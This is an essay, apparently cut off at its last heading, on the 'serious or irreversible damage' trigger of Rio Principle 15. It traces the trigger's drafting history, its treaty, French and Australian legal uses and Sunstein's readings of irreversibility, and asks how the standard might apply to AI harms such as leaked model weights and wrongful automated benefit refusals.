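# The "serious or irreversible damage" standard of environmental law and its application to AI

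## What Principle 15 says and where it came from

In June 1992, delegations from more than 170 countries met in Rio de Janeiro for the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development, the "Earth Summit". They adopted the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a list of 27 principles. Principle 15 bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection where damage could be serious or irreversible. Ahteensuu (2022), who writes on the philosophy of risk, calls it probably the best-known and most influential wording of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before science has proven a harm. The Declaration is "soft law", a statement of purpose rather than a treaty. It is for the international courts to decide whether its standard has since come to bind states.

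Some lawyers and lawmakers now ask whether the same standard suits artificial intelligence. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A rule about uncertain and irreversible damage has an obvious appeal here, whatever its merits, because nobody can yet forecast all the harm such a model might do, or recall every copy once its developer has published the weights.

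### The wording

Principle 15 has two sentences. The first is a general commitment that "the precautionary approach shall be widely applied by States according to their capabilities". The second, operative sentence sets out a condition and a rule. The condition is that there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The rule is that governments "shall not" then treat a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

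The rule applies only when a case meets this condition. The word "threats" does not specify a probability. The drafters could have asked for likely damage, as they did in Principle 17, which requires governments to carry out an environmental impact assessment for activities "likely to have a significant adverse impact on the environment". Because the condition says "or", it covers serious damage that people can repair and, read literally, minor damage that is permanent. CEFIC, the European chemical industry's association, wrote "serious and irreversible" in a 1995 position paper, which the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) reprints. That wording would exclude both kinds of damage. The Declaration does not define "serious" or "irreversible", so courts and agencies have had to decide what they mean.

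"Lack of full scientific certainty" describes evidence that is incomplete rather than absent. Someone has to show a threat before anyone can argue about certainty. The drafters did not specify the minimum evidence needed to show one.

The measures must be "cost-effective". The Climate Convention of the same year explains this term as securing benefits "at the lowest possible cost", which means choosing the cheapest measure that works. CEFIC wanted a cost-benefit test, which is harder to pass because the protection must also be worth its cost. Principle 15 does not contain such a test, although a government that finds a measure far too expensive will probably argue that it is not "cost-effective".

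The phrase "according to their capabilities" lets poorer states do less. Wirth (1995) reports in *The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* that it appears in none of the earlier texts that served as models, and he attributes it to the summit's concern with equity between developing and developed countries. Some governments also deliberately chose "approach" over "principle". They prefer it because it carries less legal weight, according to *The Precautionary Principle*, a brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). Wirth adds a British distinction between the terms, in which an "approach" rests explicitly on science, while some versions of the "principle" might seem to reject scientific analysis.

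Principle 15 covers only the environment and does not mention human health. Applying it to AI therefore requires changing what it protects as well as the source of the threat.

Under Principle 15, a government may not use a lack of certainty as a reason to wait. The principle does not require any particular measure, such as a ban, filtering or monitoring, and a government may still reject a measure for other reasons. Suppose a ministry suspects that a solvent is seeping into an aquifer that supplies a large town, but the studies are incomplete. The ministry may not give the incomplete studies as its reason for doing nothing. It may still argue that filters would protect the wells as effectively as a ban for less money, that it cannot afford either, or that the damage would be slight and easy to clean up.

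G7 leaders made this structure clearer at their Houston summit in July 1990. Their version, reproduced by Wirth, says uncertainty is no excuse to postpone actions "which are justified in their own right". The actions therefore need a separate justification, and the precautionary sentence only prevents uncertainty from being used as an excuse to delay them. Germany similarly leaves a decision to politicians. *Precautionary principle*, from the German environment agency Umweltbundesamt, describes responses ranging from gathering information to prohibiting an activity, and leaves the choice to legislators.

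### From *Vorsorge* to Rio

Most accounts begin with the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the principle of precaution or, more loosely, of foresight. West Germany's Federal Immission Control Act of March 1974, a law on air pollution and noise, already aimed, among other things, to prevent harmful environmental effects from arising. Two years later the federal government stated as general policy that warding off imminent hazards and repairing damage is not enough, and that society must also protect natural resources and use them carefully. The Danish agency describes this 1976 text as legislation, but Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency and probably the more reliable source, calls it a government report. In 1986 the federal government issued guidelines that made precaution a guiding principle of its environmental policy.

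IISD, following the lawyers Beyerlin and Marauhn, credits the precautionary principle to Sweden, whose Environmental Protection Act of 1969 reversed the burden of proof for environmentally hazardous activities. Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, in a chapter of *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994), traces it to German ideas of good household management in the 1930s. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since one concerns a legal device and the other a habit of thought. It matters more for the Principle 15 standard that the much-quoted German passage of 1976 is about using resources carefully and mentions neither irreversible damage nor scientific certainty.

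The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) refers to irreversible damage. The charter is a non-binding resolution that passed by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. The United States voted against it (Sands and Galizzi 2012, *UN General Assembly Resolution 37/7 on a World Charter for Nature*). Paragraph 11 sets different rules for activities depending on the harm they might do. Activities "likely to cause irreversible damage to nature shall be avoided", whatever their benefits. Activities likely to pose a "significant risk" must first be exhaustively examined, and their proponents must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. If the potential adverse effects are not fully understood, these activities should not proceed.

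The 1982 text dealt with irreversibility and uncertainty in separate subparagraphs. Its flat prohibition covered only likely irreversible damage. Its clause about incomplete understanding applied to significant risks, including risks of reversible damage. Principle 15 combines irreversibility and uncertainty in one rule and drops the prohibition.

At their first conference, in Bremen in 1984, the North Sea states declared that marine damage "can be irreversible or remediable only at considerable expense and over long periods" and concluded that coastal states must not wait for proof of harm before acting. The declaration treated irreversibility as the reason for acting early, not as a test that a particular pollutant had to pass. At the London conference in 1987, the same governments dropped the word "irreversible" and targeted substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up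 in living things, even where no evidence yet proved a causal link. In 1989 the governing council of the UN's environment programme returned to the Bremen reasoning, warning that waiting for proof about marine pollutants might result in irreversible damage.

The formula that the Rio Declaration made famous dates from May 1990, when ministers from 34 countries in Europe and North America met in Bergen, Norway. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Groundwater Protection in Selected Countries* calls their declaration the first international statement of the precautionary principle. The North Sea texts stated the principle earlier, but the Bergen declaration is the earliest document in Wirth's drafting history with the words "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The ministers wrote that lack of full scientific certainty "should not" be a reason for postponing measures, and they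 attached no condition about cost.

The wording kept changing. At Houston two months later, the G7 leaders kept "irreversible" but dropped "serious", which made the condition much narrower. At the Second World Climate Conference in November 1990, ministers returned to Bergen's "serious or irreversible" and added "cost-effective" before "measures". The Rio Declaration kept that addition.

In March 1992, near the end of the last preparatory meeting, negotiators still had no single draft of the Rio declaration. A group from seven industrialised and seven developing countries then wrote the final version in private, with the chairman, Tommy Koh, directly involved, and the summit approved it unchanged. Its verb is firmer than Bergen's ("shall not" instead of "should not"), but its wording is softer almost everywhere else. Bergen's ministers had declared that policies "must be based on the precautionary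 principle". Under the Rio text, states are to apply a precautionary "approach" widely, as far as their capabilities allow, through cost-effective measures. Wirth credits Principle 15 with codifying precaution at the global level for the first time, but finds it less forward-looking than many of its predecessors.

### The triggers in three treaties

Governments opened the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change and the Convention on Biological Diversity for signature at the same summit. A third treaty, the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), governs the movement of living modified organisms across borders. All three contain a sentence structured like Principle 15, but only one has the same trigger.

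| Provision | Trigger | Does it name irreversible damage? | Cost condition in the provision | What uncertainty may not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Convention, Article 3(3) | "threats of serious or irreversible damage" | Yes | Measures "should be cost-effective" | Serve as a reason for postponing measures ("should not") |
| Convention on Biological Diversity, preamble | "a threat of significant reduction or loss of biological diversity" | No | None | Serve as a reason for postponing measures ("should not") |
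| Cartagena Protocol, Article 10(6) | "potential adverse effects" of a living modified organism on biological diversity | No, though Article 1 refers to Principle 15 | None | Prevent the importing state from taking a decision ("shall not") |

The biodiversity wording overlaps with irreversibility, since nobody can bring back an extinct species. But it can also cover reversible harm, because a population may recover from a "significant reduction". The wording appears in the preamble, among the considerations the parties noted before the articles.

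The Cartagena Protocol has the lowest trigger of the three, requiring only potential adverse effects. Yet its parties reaffirmed Principle 15 in the preamble and stated in Article 1 that they were acting in accordance with it. An exporting country could argue that these references bring in the threshold of serious or irreversible damage. On the wording alone, I think the importing country has the stronger argument, since Article 10(6) sets its own condition and Article 2(4) preserves each party's right to act more protectively than the Protocol requires.

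Irreversibility is rarer still outside these treaties. *Selected Statements of the Precautionary Principle/Approach* (1999), an appendix to an Australian parliamentary report, collects six statements made in or under conventions, on subjects from the ozone layer to the Baltic Sea. Only the Climate Convention's statement mentions irreversible damage. The 1992 convention for the North-East Atlantic, for instance, requires governments to act on "reasonable grounds for concern" that a substance may harm health or marine life or interfere with legitimate uses of the sea, whether or not the harm would last.

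### Prevention, and stronger forms of precaution

Prevention is an older idea than precaution. It means acting against a harm whose causes and likelihood people already understand. Bándi, in *Commentary on Strasbourg Principle no. 15* (2023), finds it in the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941 and concerned fumes drifting from a Canadian smelter into the United States. The Rio Declaration covers prevention separately in Principle 2, which requires states to ensure that activities they control do not damage the environment of other states. Principle 2 has no clause about scientific certainty.

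Umweltbundesamt distinguishes prevention from precaution by the state of knowledge. If damage is "foreseeable with a reasonable degree of probability", the authorities are dealing with a danger and must prevent it. Precaution covers cases where knowledge of the nature, extent, probability or causes of the damage is incomplete. Limits on car exhaust, IISD's example, are preventive because the effects of exhaust on air quality are familiar. The terms are easy to confuse, since Principle 15 is itself about measures "to prevent" degradation. The same pollutant can also move from precaution to prevention as research establishes the causal link.

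Writers commonly distinguish weak versions of the precautionary principle from strong ones, with Rio as the standard example of a weak version. The usual example of a strong version is the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which came from a meeting at the Wingspread centre in Racine, Wisconsin, in January 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the participants as about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists. Their statement applies to any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if the harm is neither serious nor irreversible. It says that "precautionary measures should be taken" in such cases, whereas Rio only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The participants set no cost condition, and they placed the burden of proof on the proponent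 of the activity, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

General descriptions of the precautionary principle are most often wrong about the burden of proof. Principle 15 does not mention it, but IISD and Bándi both present its reversal as a feature of the precautionary principle itself. Umweltbundesamt is more careful and says that, in German law, the principle makes it possible to shift the burden once there are plausible or serious indications of a risk.

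The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds the weak versions sensible, and *Precautions & nature* describes them as versions "to which no reasonable person could object". But a rule that removes only one excuse for delay settles few disputes about what to do. The strong form demands more and is more contested. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects it, arguing that every course, including inaction, creates some risk. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends it for making firms research the risks of their own products.

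"Strong" and "weak" describe how much a version of the principle demands, not its legal force. The Wingspread text is strong but not binding, while the Climate Convention puts a weak version into a treaty. The principle also did not simply grow stronger over time. The World Charter of 1982, which puts the burden on proponents and instructs them not to proceed when effects are poorly understood, is closer to Wingspread than to the declaration that governments adopted at Rio ten years later.

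## What counts as serious and what counts as irreversible

Principle 15 defines neither "serious" nor "irreversible". Seriousness grows with the area a harm covers and the value of what people or nature stand to lose. In the Telstra case of 2006, an Australian court listed eight factors for weighing seriousness. Lawyers and economists use "irreversible" in at least three senses, and the same harm can be irreversible in one and reversible in another.

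### Three readings of "irreversible"

On a strict reading, damage is irreversible only if it is physically impossible to undo. A death is the plainest example. On a practical reading, damage is also irreversible if people could undo it only at extraordinary cost or over a very long time. A strip-mined hillside, for example, might regain its soil and forest after several centuries, too late to benefit the people who live beside it now.

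On a no-substitute reading, a loss is irreversible if nothing could take the place of what people have lost. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a wild river. Engineers could build an artificial watercourse, but someone who valued the river for its origins and history would not accept it as a substitute. The loss of a crushed refrigerator is irreversible on the strict reading, since that particular machine is gone for good, but not on the no-substitute reading, because the owner can buy another.

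The drafting history gives some support to the strict reading. In their Bremen declaration, the North Sea states listed damage that is slow and expensive to repair separately from irreversible damage, which suggests that "irreversible" did not cover it. The Rio Declaration uses "irreversible" without this addition. Its drafters may have meant to exclude such damage, or may have thought the word already covered it. Later texts have often avoided the ambiguity by naming both kinds of damage, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models does.

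### Why the word needs a limit

Read strictly, "irreversible" covers everything anyone does. Sunstein argues that every loss is irreversible in some sense because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, those working hours will never come back. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, nobody will have the oil when they otherwise would have had it. When a new highway opens, nobody can use the land for anything else that month, even if a later government tears up the road. A narrow enough description therefore makes any act irreversible, so the strict reading can't separate the cases that call for precaution from those that don't.

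Sunstein observes that environmentalists who worry about irreversibility have in mind large changes for the worse that are permanent or nearly so. Requiring irreversible harm to be large would exclude trivial permanent losses, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth, but it would also make irreversibility one more aspect of seriousness. Permanent harm is worse than temporary harm of the same kind, just as widespread harm is worse than local harm, so a legal standard that already covers "serious" damage hardly needs a separate word for permanence.

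The practical reading has a different weakness. Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, measured by what restoration would cost. People can restore many damaged places if they spend enough. No point on that continuum marks where the cost becomes extraordinary, so a court or agency has to choose one. The cost also changes over time. Later generations will probably be richer and know more, so they may easily repair damage that nobody could afford to repair today. That is an argument for waiting, although Sunstein adds that waiting may also leave those generations with fewer ways to respond.

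Sunstein proposes two limits that are more precise. The first comes from economics and already appears in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006), which separates an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle" from a principle for catastrophes. Under the first principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. Economists call the value of that ability "option value", by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy an asset later at a fixed price.

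The 2008 essay traces the idea to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who asked in 1974 whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. To illustrate their argument with invented figures, suppose that logging would earn $100 million today or $90 million next year. The standing forest is worth either $140 million or $40 million to the public, with equal odds, and a study due next year will show which. On average the forest is worth $90 million, so a comparison made today favours logging. But an authority that waits for the study can keep the forest if the value is high and log it if the value is low. The expected value of waiting is half of $140 million plus half of $90 million, or $115 million, which is $15 million more than logging today would earn.

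The advantage depends on three conditions that Fisher later set out: uncertainty about costs and benefits, a prospect that the uncertainty will shrink over time, and at least one irreversible choice. Without the study, waiting would be worth only $90 million. If crews could cheaply restore a felled redwood forest, the authority could log at once and correct any mistake later. Jones's tennis game does not meet the conditions either, because Jones learns nothing tomorrow that would have made the lost hours worth protecting.

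Option value does not always favour the environment. Economists call an investment irreversible when its cost is sunk, as it is for much pollution control. A power company that rebuilds its plants to cut emissions can't get the money back if the threat turns out to be small. Fisher concluded that, in the abstract, uncertainty about the climate might justify investing either earlier or later. Sunstein favours cutting emissions because he thinks the likely losses from climate change are large enough to justify it. Irreversible losses on both sides also support his wider argument that precaution can count against every option.

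Sunstein's other limit comes from environmental ethics and matches the no-substitute reading. People who call the loss of a species irreversible usually mean that it was unique and that money is the wrong measure of its loss. They do not necessarily think the species is infinitely valuable, since they still accept trade-offs and will pay only a limited amount to save it. This limit excludes refrigerators, but Sunstein admits that it is hard to turn into a rule. A court would need evidence of what people regard as irreplaceable, and people may well disagree about that.

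Sunstein associates option value with climate change and uniqueness with the extinction of species. Neither idea is limited to the environment, and Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applies both to public health and to medicine. Uniqueness helps to identify which losses count as irreversible. Option value explains why an irreversible loss deserves extra caution while people are still learning about it, but does little to settle how permanent a loss must be.

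### What "or" and "and" do

Whether "serious" and "irreversible" are joined by "or" or "and" affects when the standard applies as much as either adjective does. The table compares the "or" in the Rio Declaration with the "and" in Article 5 of France's Charter for the Environment, for cases where the science is uncertain.

| Kind of damage | Example | Under "or" | Under "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible | An introduced predator wipes out a bird species found on one island | Qualifies | Qualifies |
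| Serious but reversible | A chemical makes a region's groundwater undrinkable for several years | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
| Irreversible but not serious | Builders permanently clear a tiny wood with no wildlife | Qualifies on a literal reading | Does not qualify |
| Neither | Roadworks cloud a stream for an afternoon | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |

If "or" is read literally, the permanent loss of a tiny wood meets the standard even though the damage is trivial. A court can avoid this result by reading "damage" to exclude trifles, or by lowering the required magnitude as permanence increases. The second approach is probably better because it gives "irreversible" some effect. A moderate loss that would not be serious if it lasted a year could then qualify if it were permanent.

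France chose "and" rather than "or", and its parliament discussed the choice in unusual detail. Article 5 of the 2004 Charter for the Environment, which became part of the constitution in March 2005, applies when damage, though scientifically uncertain, could affect the environment "de manière grave et irréversible" (*Loi constitutionnelle no 2005-205 du 1er mars 2005*, Journal officiel, 2005). The Constitutional Council translates this as "may seriously and irreversibly harm the environment".

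The change from Rio's wording dates from the Barnier Act, a 1995 environmental statute. The Coppens commission, which prepared the Charter, later offered two versions of the trigger, according to *Rapport sur le projet de loi constitutionnelle (N° 992)* (Kosciusko-Morizet, 2004), the report on the constitutional bill for the National Assembly's law committee. One version required consequences that were grave and "difficilement réversibles" (hard to reverse), and the other required them to be grave or irreversible. The government took "and" from the first and "irreversible" from the second, so the constitutional text is stricter than either.

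Several witnesses asked the committee to restore "or", among them the economist Olivier Godard, the law professor Geneviève Viney and the consumer group UFC-Que choisir. Kosciusko-Morizet defended "and", arguing that officials and judges would find a strict condition easier to apply, and that many people feared putting the precautionary principle into the constitution at all. But the report accepted that requiring damage to be both serious and irreversible would be harder to defend for health, which Article 5 does not cover.

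France had a further reason to make precaution compulsory in fewer cases, because Article 5 imposes stronger duties than the Rio Declaration. Rio bars using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, while Article 5 requires public authorities to assess the risk and ensure that someone takes provisional, proportionate measures. Kosciusko-Morizet compares Article 5's structure to Article 16 of the French constitution, which gives the president emergency powers under strict conditions.

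The Charter's treatment of serious but reversible harm is less convincing. Kosciusko-Morizet points to Article 4, under which everyone must contribute to repairing the environmental damage they cause. But repair comes after the damage, and it requires somebody who caused the harm and can pay. Prevention covers reversible harms whose causes people already understand. Under the Charter, neither repair nor prevention provides for early action against a suspected harm that is serious and repairable but still scientifically uncertain.

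"And" also makes the meaning of "irreversible" more important, because a government that can't show permanence loses the case, whereas under "or" it may still rely on seriousness. In 2004 Martial Saddier, who reported on the same bill for the economic affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale, drew up a table of risks inside and outside Article 5 that shows how unstable the word can be. He placed nitrates in groundwater outside, partly because the water gradually recovers once farmers reduce their discharges. He also excluded global warming, because he thought that science had already established the risk and that any human contribution was not irreversible, since governments could regulate emissions.

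That reasoning confuses stopping a cause with undoing its effects. A government can halt emissions without removing the gas already in the air. Sunstein, writing four years later, treats climate change as irreversible for all practical purposes because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Saddier applied a much looser standard to bees. The table counts bee deaths suspected to be caused by two insecticides, Gaucho and Régent, as grave and irreversible, although bee populations may recover if farmers stop using the products. Each death is irreversible, but counting individual deaths would make the damage from almost any insecticide irreversible.

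Two deputies on the Assemblée nationale committee, Yves Cochet and Geneviève Perrin-Gaillard, proposed amendments to replace "and" with "or", but the committee rejected both. Cochet said that pipes near the AZF chemical plant in Toulouse had carried mustard gas and could have killed thousands of people had they exploded, a danger he called grave but not irreversible. He said the disappearance of polar bears would be irreversible but not necessarily grave, since many species die out naturally. The committee's chairman was surprised that anyone would not consider the loss of polar bears grave. The mustard gas example is even stranger, because thousands of deaths are irreversible in the ordinary sense. It makes sense only if "irreversible" refers to whether the environment recovers, and people do not count as part of the environment.

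A standard for AI would have to cover harm to people directly, as some versions of the precautionary principle already do. San Francisco's ordinance, which Sunstein quotes, keeps Rio's "or" and applies to serious or irreversible damage "to people or nature". Under that wording, the damage from Cochet's gas pipes would count as both serious and irreversible.

### Irreparable, irretrievable, irremediable

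Three other legal terms sound like synonyms for "irreversible", but each answers a different question.

Courts use the term "irreparable" harm mainly when deciding whether to grant an interim injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until the case is decided. The court asks whether money or a later judgment could make up for what the claimant would lose in the meantime. A village that loses one fishing season during a lawsuit may suffer irreparable harm even if the fish return next year. Crushing someone's refrigerator is irreversible but reparable, because paying the owner its price makes up for the loss. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) brings the two terms closer together, describing some losses as irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier state or because whatever can be done is not enough.

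American courts once presumed that environmental harm was irreparable. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987), but added that money can seldom remedy environmental injury, which is often "permanent or at least of long duration, i.e., irreparable". Long-lasting harm could therefore count as irreparable, much as it counts as irreversible on the practical reading of that word. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Court held that a claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely, whereas Principle 15 requires only a threat. Judges also weigh the harm an injunction might do. Sunstein gives the example of an order closing a logging road, which could stop crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through a forest.

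The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and to disclose any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". The phrase refers to what an agency's decision uses up or rules out. An agency that builds a dam must disclose the concrete and money it uses and the valley it floods, whether or not the dam damages anything else. An accidental oil spill can do irreversible damage to a coastline, but it is not a commitment because no one decided on it. Congress reinforced this focus on the decision in 2023, when it limited the phrase to "Federal resources".

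Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, explained in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989) that officials are less likely to abandon a nearly finished project than one they have barely begun. If they commit to a project before they have such a study, the environment faces a greater risk even though no physical damage has yet occurred. The statute doesn't forbid them to go ahead once they have considered the effects. Sunstein sees the early study as a way to preserve option value, since it informs officials while they can still change course.

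Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should judge the severity of an impact by its scale, scope and irremediable character. An impact is irremediable to the extent that the people affected cannot be restored to a position at least equivalent to the one they had before. Because an equivalent position is enough, a family that loses its house to a mine may have a remedy in a comparable house elsewhere. Irremediability is one element of severity here, rather than an alternative to it as in Rio or an additional condition as in France. Delay can also make a harm irremediable, so under the Guiding Principles a company that cannot deal with every impact at once should give priority to the most severe and to those that would become irremediable if it waited.

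### Testing the readings on four cases

| Case | Physically impossible to undo? | Extraordinary cost or very long time? | No substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extinct species | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| A polluted aquifer | Usually not | Depends on the pollutant and the rock | Usually not, if people can get water elsewhere |
| Leaked model weights | Not for a single copy | Yes, once copies have spread | Yes, for the lost control over who can run the model |
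| A benefit refusal, later repaid | Not for the money | No | Not for the money, but perhaps for what the claimant lost meanwhile |

Extinction is a clear case of irreversible damage, which is probably why writers on irreversibility return to it so often. But whether a loss counts as irreversible depends on whether it is described as the loss of one population or of the whole species. If a bird dies out in one valley and survives in the next, conservationists may be able to reintroduce it, which is impossible once the last population is gone.

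Whether damage to the aquifer is irreversible depends on the reading. Some groundwater clears within years after the pollution stops, and engineers can pump out and treat some of the rest, but other pollutants may persist for generations. Even when the aquifer is beyond practical repair, a town can often pipe in water from elsewhere. A lawyer who wanted precaution under Article 5 would therefore argue for the practical reading, and an opponent would argue that the piped water is a substitute.

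Suppose thieves copy the weights of a general-purpose AI model and post them online. A full recall is physically possible, since anyone who has a copy can delete it, but the developer doesn't know who has copies and can't confirm that they are gone. The developer still has the model and has lost only exclusive control over it. Nothing can replace that control, although it matters less as other developers release comparable models.

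The developer can't reverse the spread of the leaked copies, but the leak itself is not irreversible damage. The damage depends on what people do with the copies, and it may be grave, trivial or easily repaired. A legal test would need evidence of both the lost control and the harm that could follow. Deliberately publishing weights is closer to the American idea of an irretrievable commitment, since the decision is final whether or not any harm comes of it. Withholding the weights preserves the option of publishing them later. It also causes a loss of the kind Sunstein saw in the delayed Alaskan oil, because people who could have used the model in the meantime will not get that time back.

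Nobody can relive a lost month, but a legal test can't count that alone as irreversible damage, because every late payment would then qualify. Suppose an automated system wrongly refuses a disabled tenant's housing benefit, and the agency repays the full amount with interest eight months later. If the tenant borrowed from a relative and has since repaid the loan, the agency has largely undone the harm. If the landlord evicted the tenant in the third month, or the tenant stopped buying medicine, repayment may not restore what the tenant lost. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), when it required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because a person with no other income may have nothing to live on while waiting for officials to correct a mistake.

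The choice between "or" and "and" matters more when a system affects many people. A system that wrongly refuses benefits to 50,000 people does serious harm even if the agency eventually repays them all. That harm would meet Rio's "serious or irreversible" standard if the standard were extended to cover people. With the French "and", someone would also have to show that the refusals threatened lasting losses, such as evictions or untreated illness.

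## How a court decides that there is a threat: the Australian test

Australian judges have had to decide what counts as a threat of "serious or irreversible" damage because the country's parliaments have put the phrase into the laws under which officials approve roads, mines and logging. Australia's governments agreed on a wording of the precautionary principle in May 1992, a month before the Rio summit. Like the Bergen declaration, it uses "should not" and sets no cost condition. Many state laws now include the principle, as Schuijers recounts in *Responding to Ecological Uncertainty in the Context of Climate Change* (2023). The federal Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act of 1999 requires the environment minister to take account of it in 28 kinds of decision.

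### Leatch: caution without a threshold

In *Leatch v National Parks and Wildlife Service* (1993), an objector appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales against a licence that let a council take or kill protected animals while building a road at Nowra. The state's wildlife service had granted the licence. The animals included the giant burrowing frog, and biologists knew very little about its numbers, habitat or behaviour. The wildlife statute did not mention the precautionary principle, but Justice Stein called the principle "a statement of common sense". He reasoned that decision-makers should be cautious when uncertain or ignorant about the nature or scope of environmental harm, and he refused the licence.

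The gap in knowledge about the frog was enough for Stein. He said the principle was directed at "serious or irreversible harm" but did not need to decide which of the two the road threatened. Estcourt, in *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings*, identifies Leatch as apparently the first case in which Stein's court considered the nature of the principle. The decision left later judges without a threshold, because biologists have gaps in their knowledge of almost every species. In 1997 Justice Wheeler, deciding a forestry dispute in Western Australia, added that the principle calls for caution but not inaction, and does not generally dictate one course of action.

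### Telstra: the antennas at Cheltenham

Justice Preston, chief judge of the same New South Wales court, set a threshold for deciding that there is a threat in *Telstra Corporation Ltd v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006). The phone company Telstra proposed to install two panel antennas on the roof of a recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor mobile phone coverage. Residents feared that the radio-frequency energy would harm their health. The council's officers recommended approval, but the council refused the application and Telstra appealed.

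*Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) explains that the appeal was a "merits review", in which the judge takes the council's place and makes the decision afresh. The planning statute required the decision-maker to consider "the public interest". Preston held that the public interest included the principles of ecologically sustainable development, one of which is the precautionary principle.

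Telstra called expert evidence, and the court appointed its own expert. Preston accepted the experts' evidence that the antennas "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". The council relied mainly on residents who were not experts. They argued that the court should apply the precautionary principle even if the emissions complied with the safety standards.

Preston held that the principle applies only if two conditions are both met:

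1. There is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage.
2. There is scientific uncertainty about the nature and scope of that damage.

The first condition can be met before any damage has occurred, but the threatened damage must be more than negligible. A decision-maker should consult the people affected as well as experts, and should ask whether anyone has produced scientifically reasonable scenarios or models of the possible harm. But scientific evidence must support the threat. EU law has a similar evidence requirement, since it bars action against "hypothetical" risks.

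Telstra's proposal did not meet the first condition. The emissions complied with the public health and safety standard, and Preston found no evidence of a threat. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, he considered the residents' fears unsubstantiated and without rational foundation. He therefore gave them little weight as evidence that the antennas were dangerous or would make the suburb less pleasant to live in. Telstra got permission, subject to conditions.

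The order of the two conditions was decisive. Preston required evidence of a threat first, so doubt alone could not trigger the principle. The residents had argued that the court should refuse the antennas because nobody could prove they were safe. But nobody can prove that any technology is perfectly safe, so a court that accepted this argument would have to accept it against every phone, radio and power line.

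The two conditions are harder to separate than this suggests. Preston said that a decision-maker should not evaluate scientific uncertainty when deciding whether a threat exists. Yet one of his factors for judging uncertainty is whether there is sufficient evidence that serious or irreversible harm might occur, which nearly repeats the question of whether there is a threat. The overlap did not matter at Cheltenham, where the experts agreed, but it would if a minority of qualified scientists believed in a danger that most of their colleagues rejected. A judge could then treat their dissent either as too little evidence of a threat or as the uncertainty that calls for precaution.

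Preston's reliance on the safety standard also had a precedent. In an earlier dispute over a phone tower, Baulkham Hills council wanted to require compliance with the national radiation standard and also limit the field strength at any home to one volt per metre. According to a summary on the UN's environmental law portal, InforMEA, Justice Pain quoted another tribunal's view that its job was to apply the existing standards and "not to pioneer standards of its own". That is sensible when a competent body has studied the hazard and set a limit. But a new technology may have no such standard, and a judge would then have to decide from the experts' scenarios alone.

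### Reversibility as one factor among eight

Preston listed eight factors for assessing "the seriousness or irreversibility" of threatened damage. Bateman and Cashmere's summary leaves out the fifth.

- How large an area the threat covers, from local to international.
- How great the possible impacts are, on both natural and human systems.
- How much people value the threatened environment.
- When the impacts would occur and how long they would last.
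- How complex the impacts are and how far they connect with one another.
- Whether acceptable means exist to manage the impacts.
- How concerned the public is, and whether its concern is rational and has a scientific or other evidential basis.
- Whether the impacts are reversible and, if so, how long reversing them would take and how difficult and expensive it would be.

Preston's list includes reversibility, but as one factor in seriousness rather than a separate trigger. The statutory wording would allow a judge to ask first whether damage is serious and, if it is not, whether it is irreversible. Preston instead used one set of factors for both words, so the permanent loss of a tiny wood would probably count as negligible because it would score low on almost every other factor.

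Under the last factor, a judge considers the time, difficulty and expense of reversing the harm, so Preston adopted the practical reading of "irreversible", at least for this test. He did not have to say how much expense is too much, because a judge weighs expense alongside the other factors.

Other Australian judges have treated "serious" and "irreversible" as alternatives. In 2019 three federal judges, hearing an appeal about Queensland's programme of catching sharks in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, said the decision-maker must find either a threat of serious damage or a threat of irreversible damage. A judge of the Federal Court of Australia quoted the passage in 2022. Its wording leaves room for irreversibility to be enough on its own. But the tribunal whose decision they were reviewing had found a threat of serious damage, so the outcome did not depend on whether irreversibility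 alone would be enough.

The list also shows that a test written for the environment can cover people. Preston included impacts on "human systems" and accepted that the principle could apply to the residents' health. Their case failed for lack of evidence, not because it concerned people rather than wildlife.

### What follows when both conditions are met

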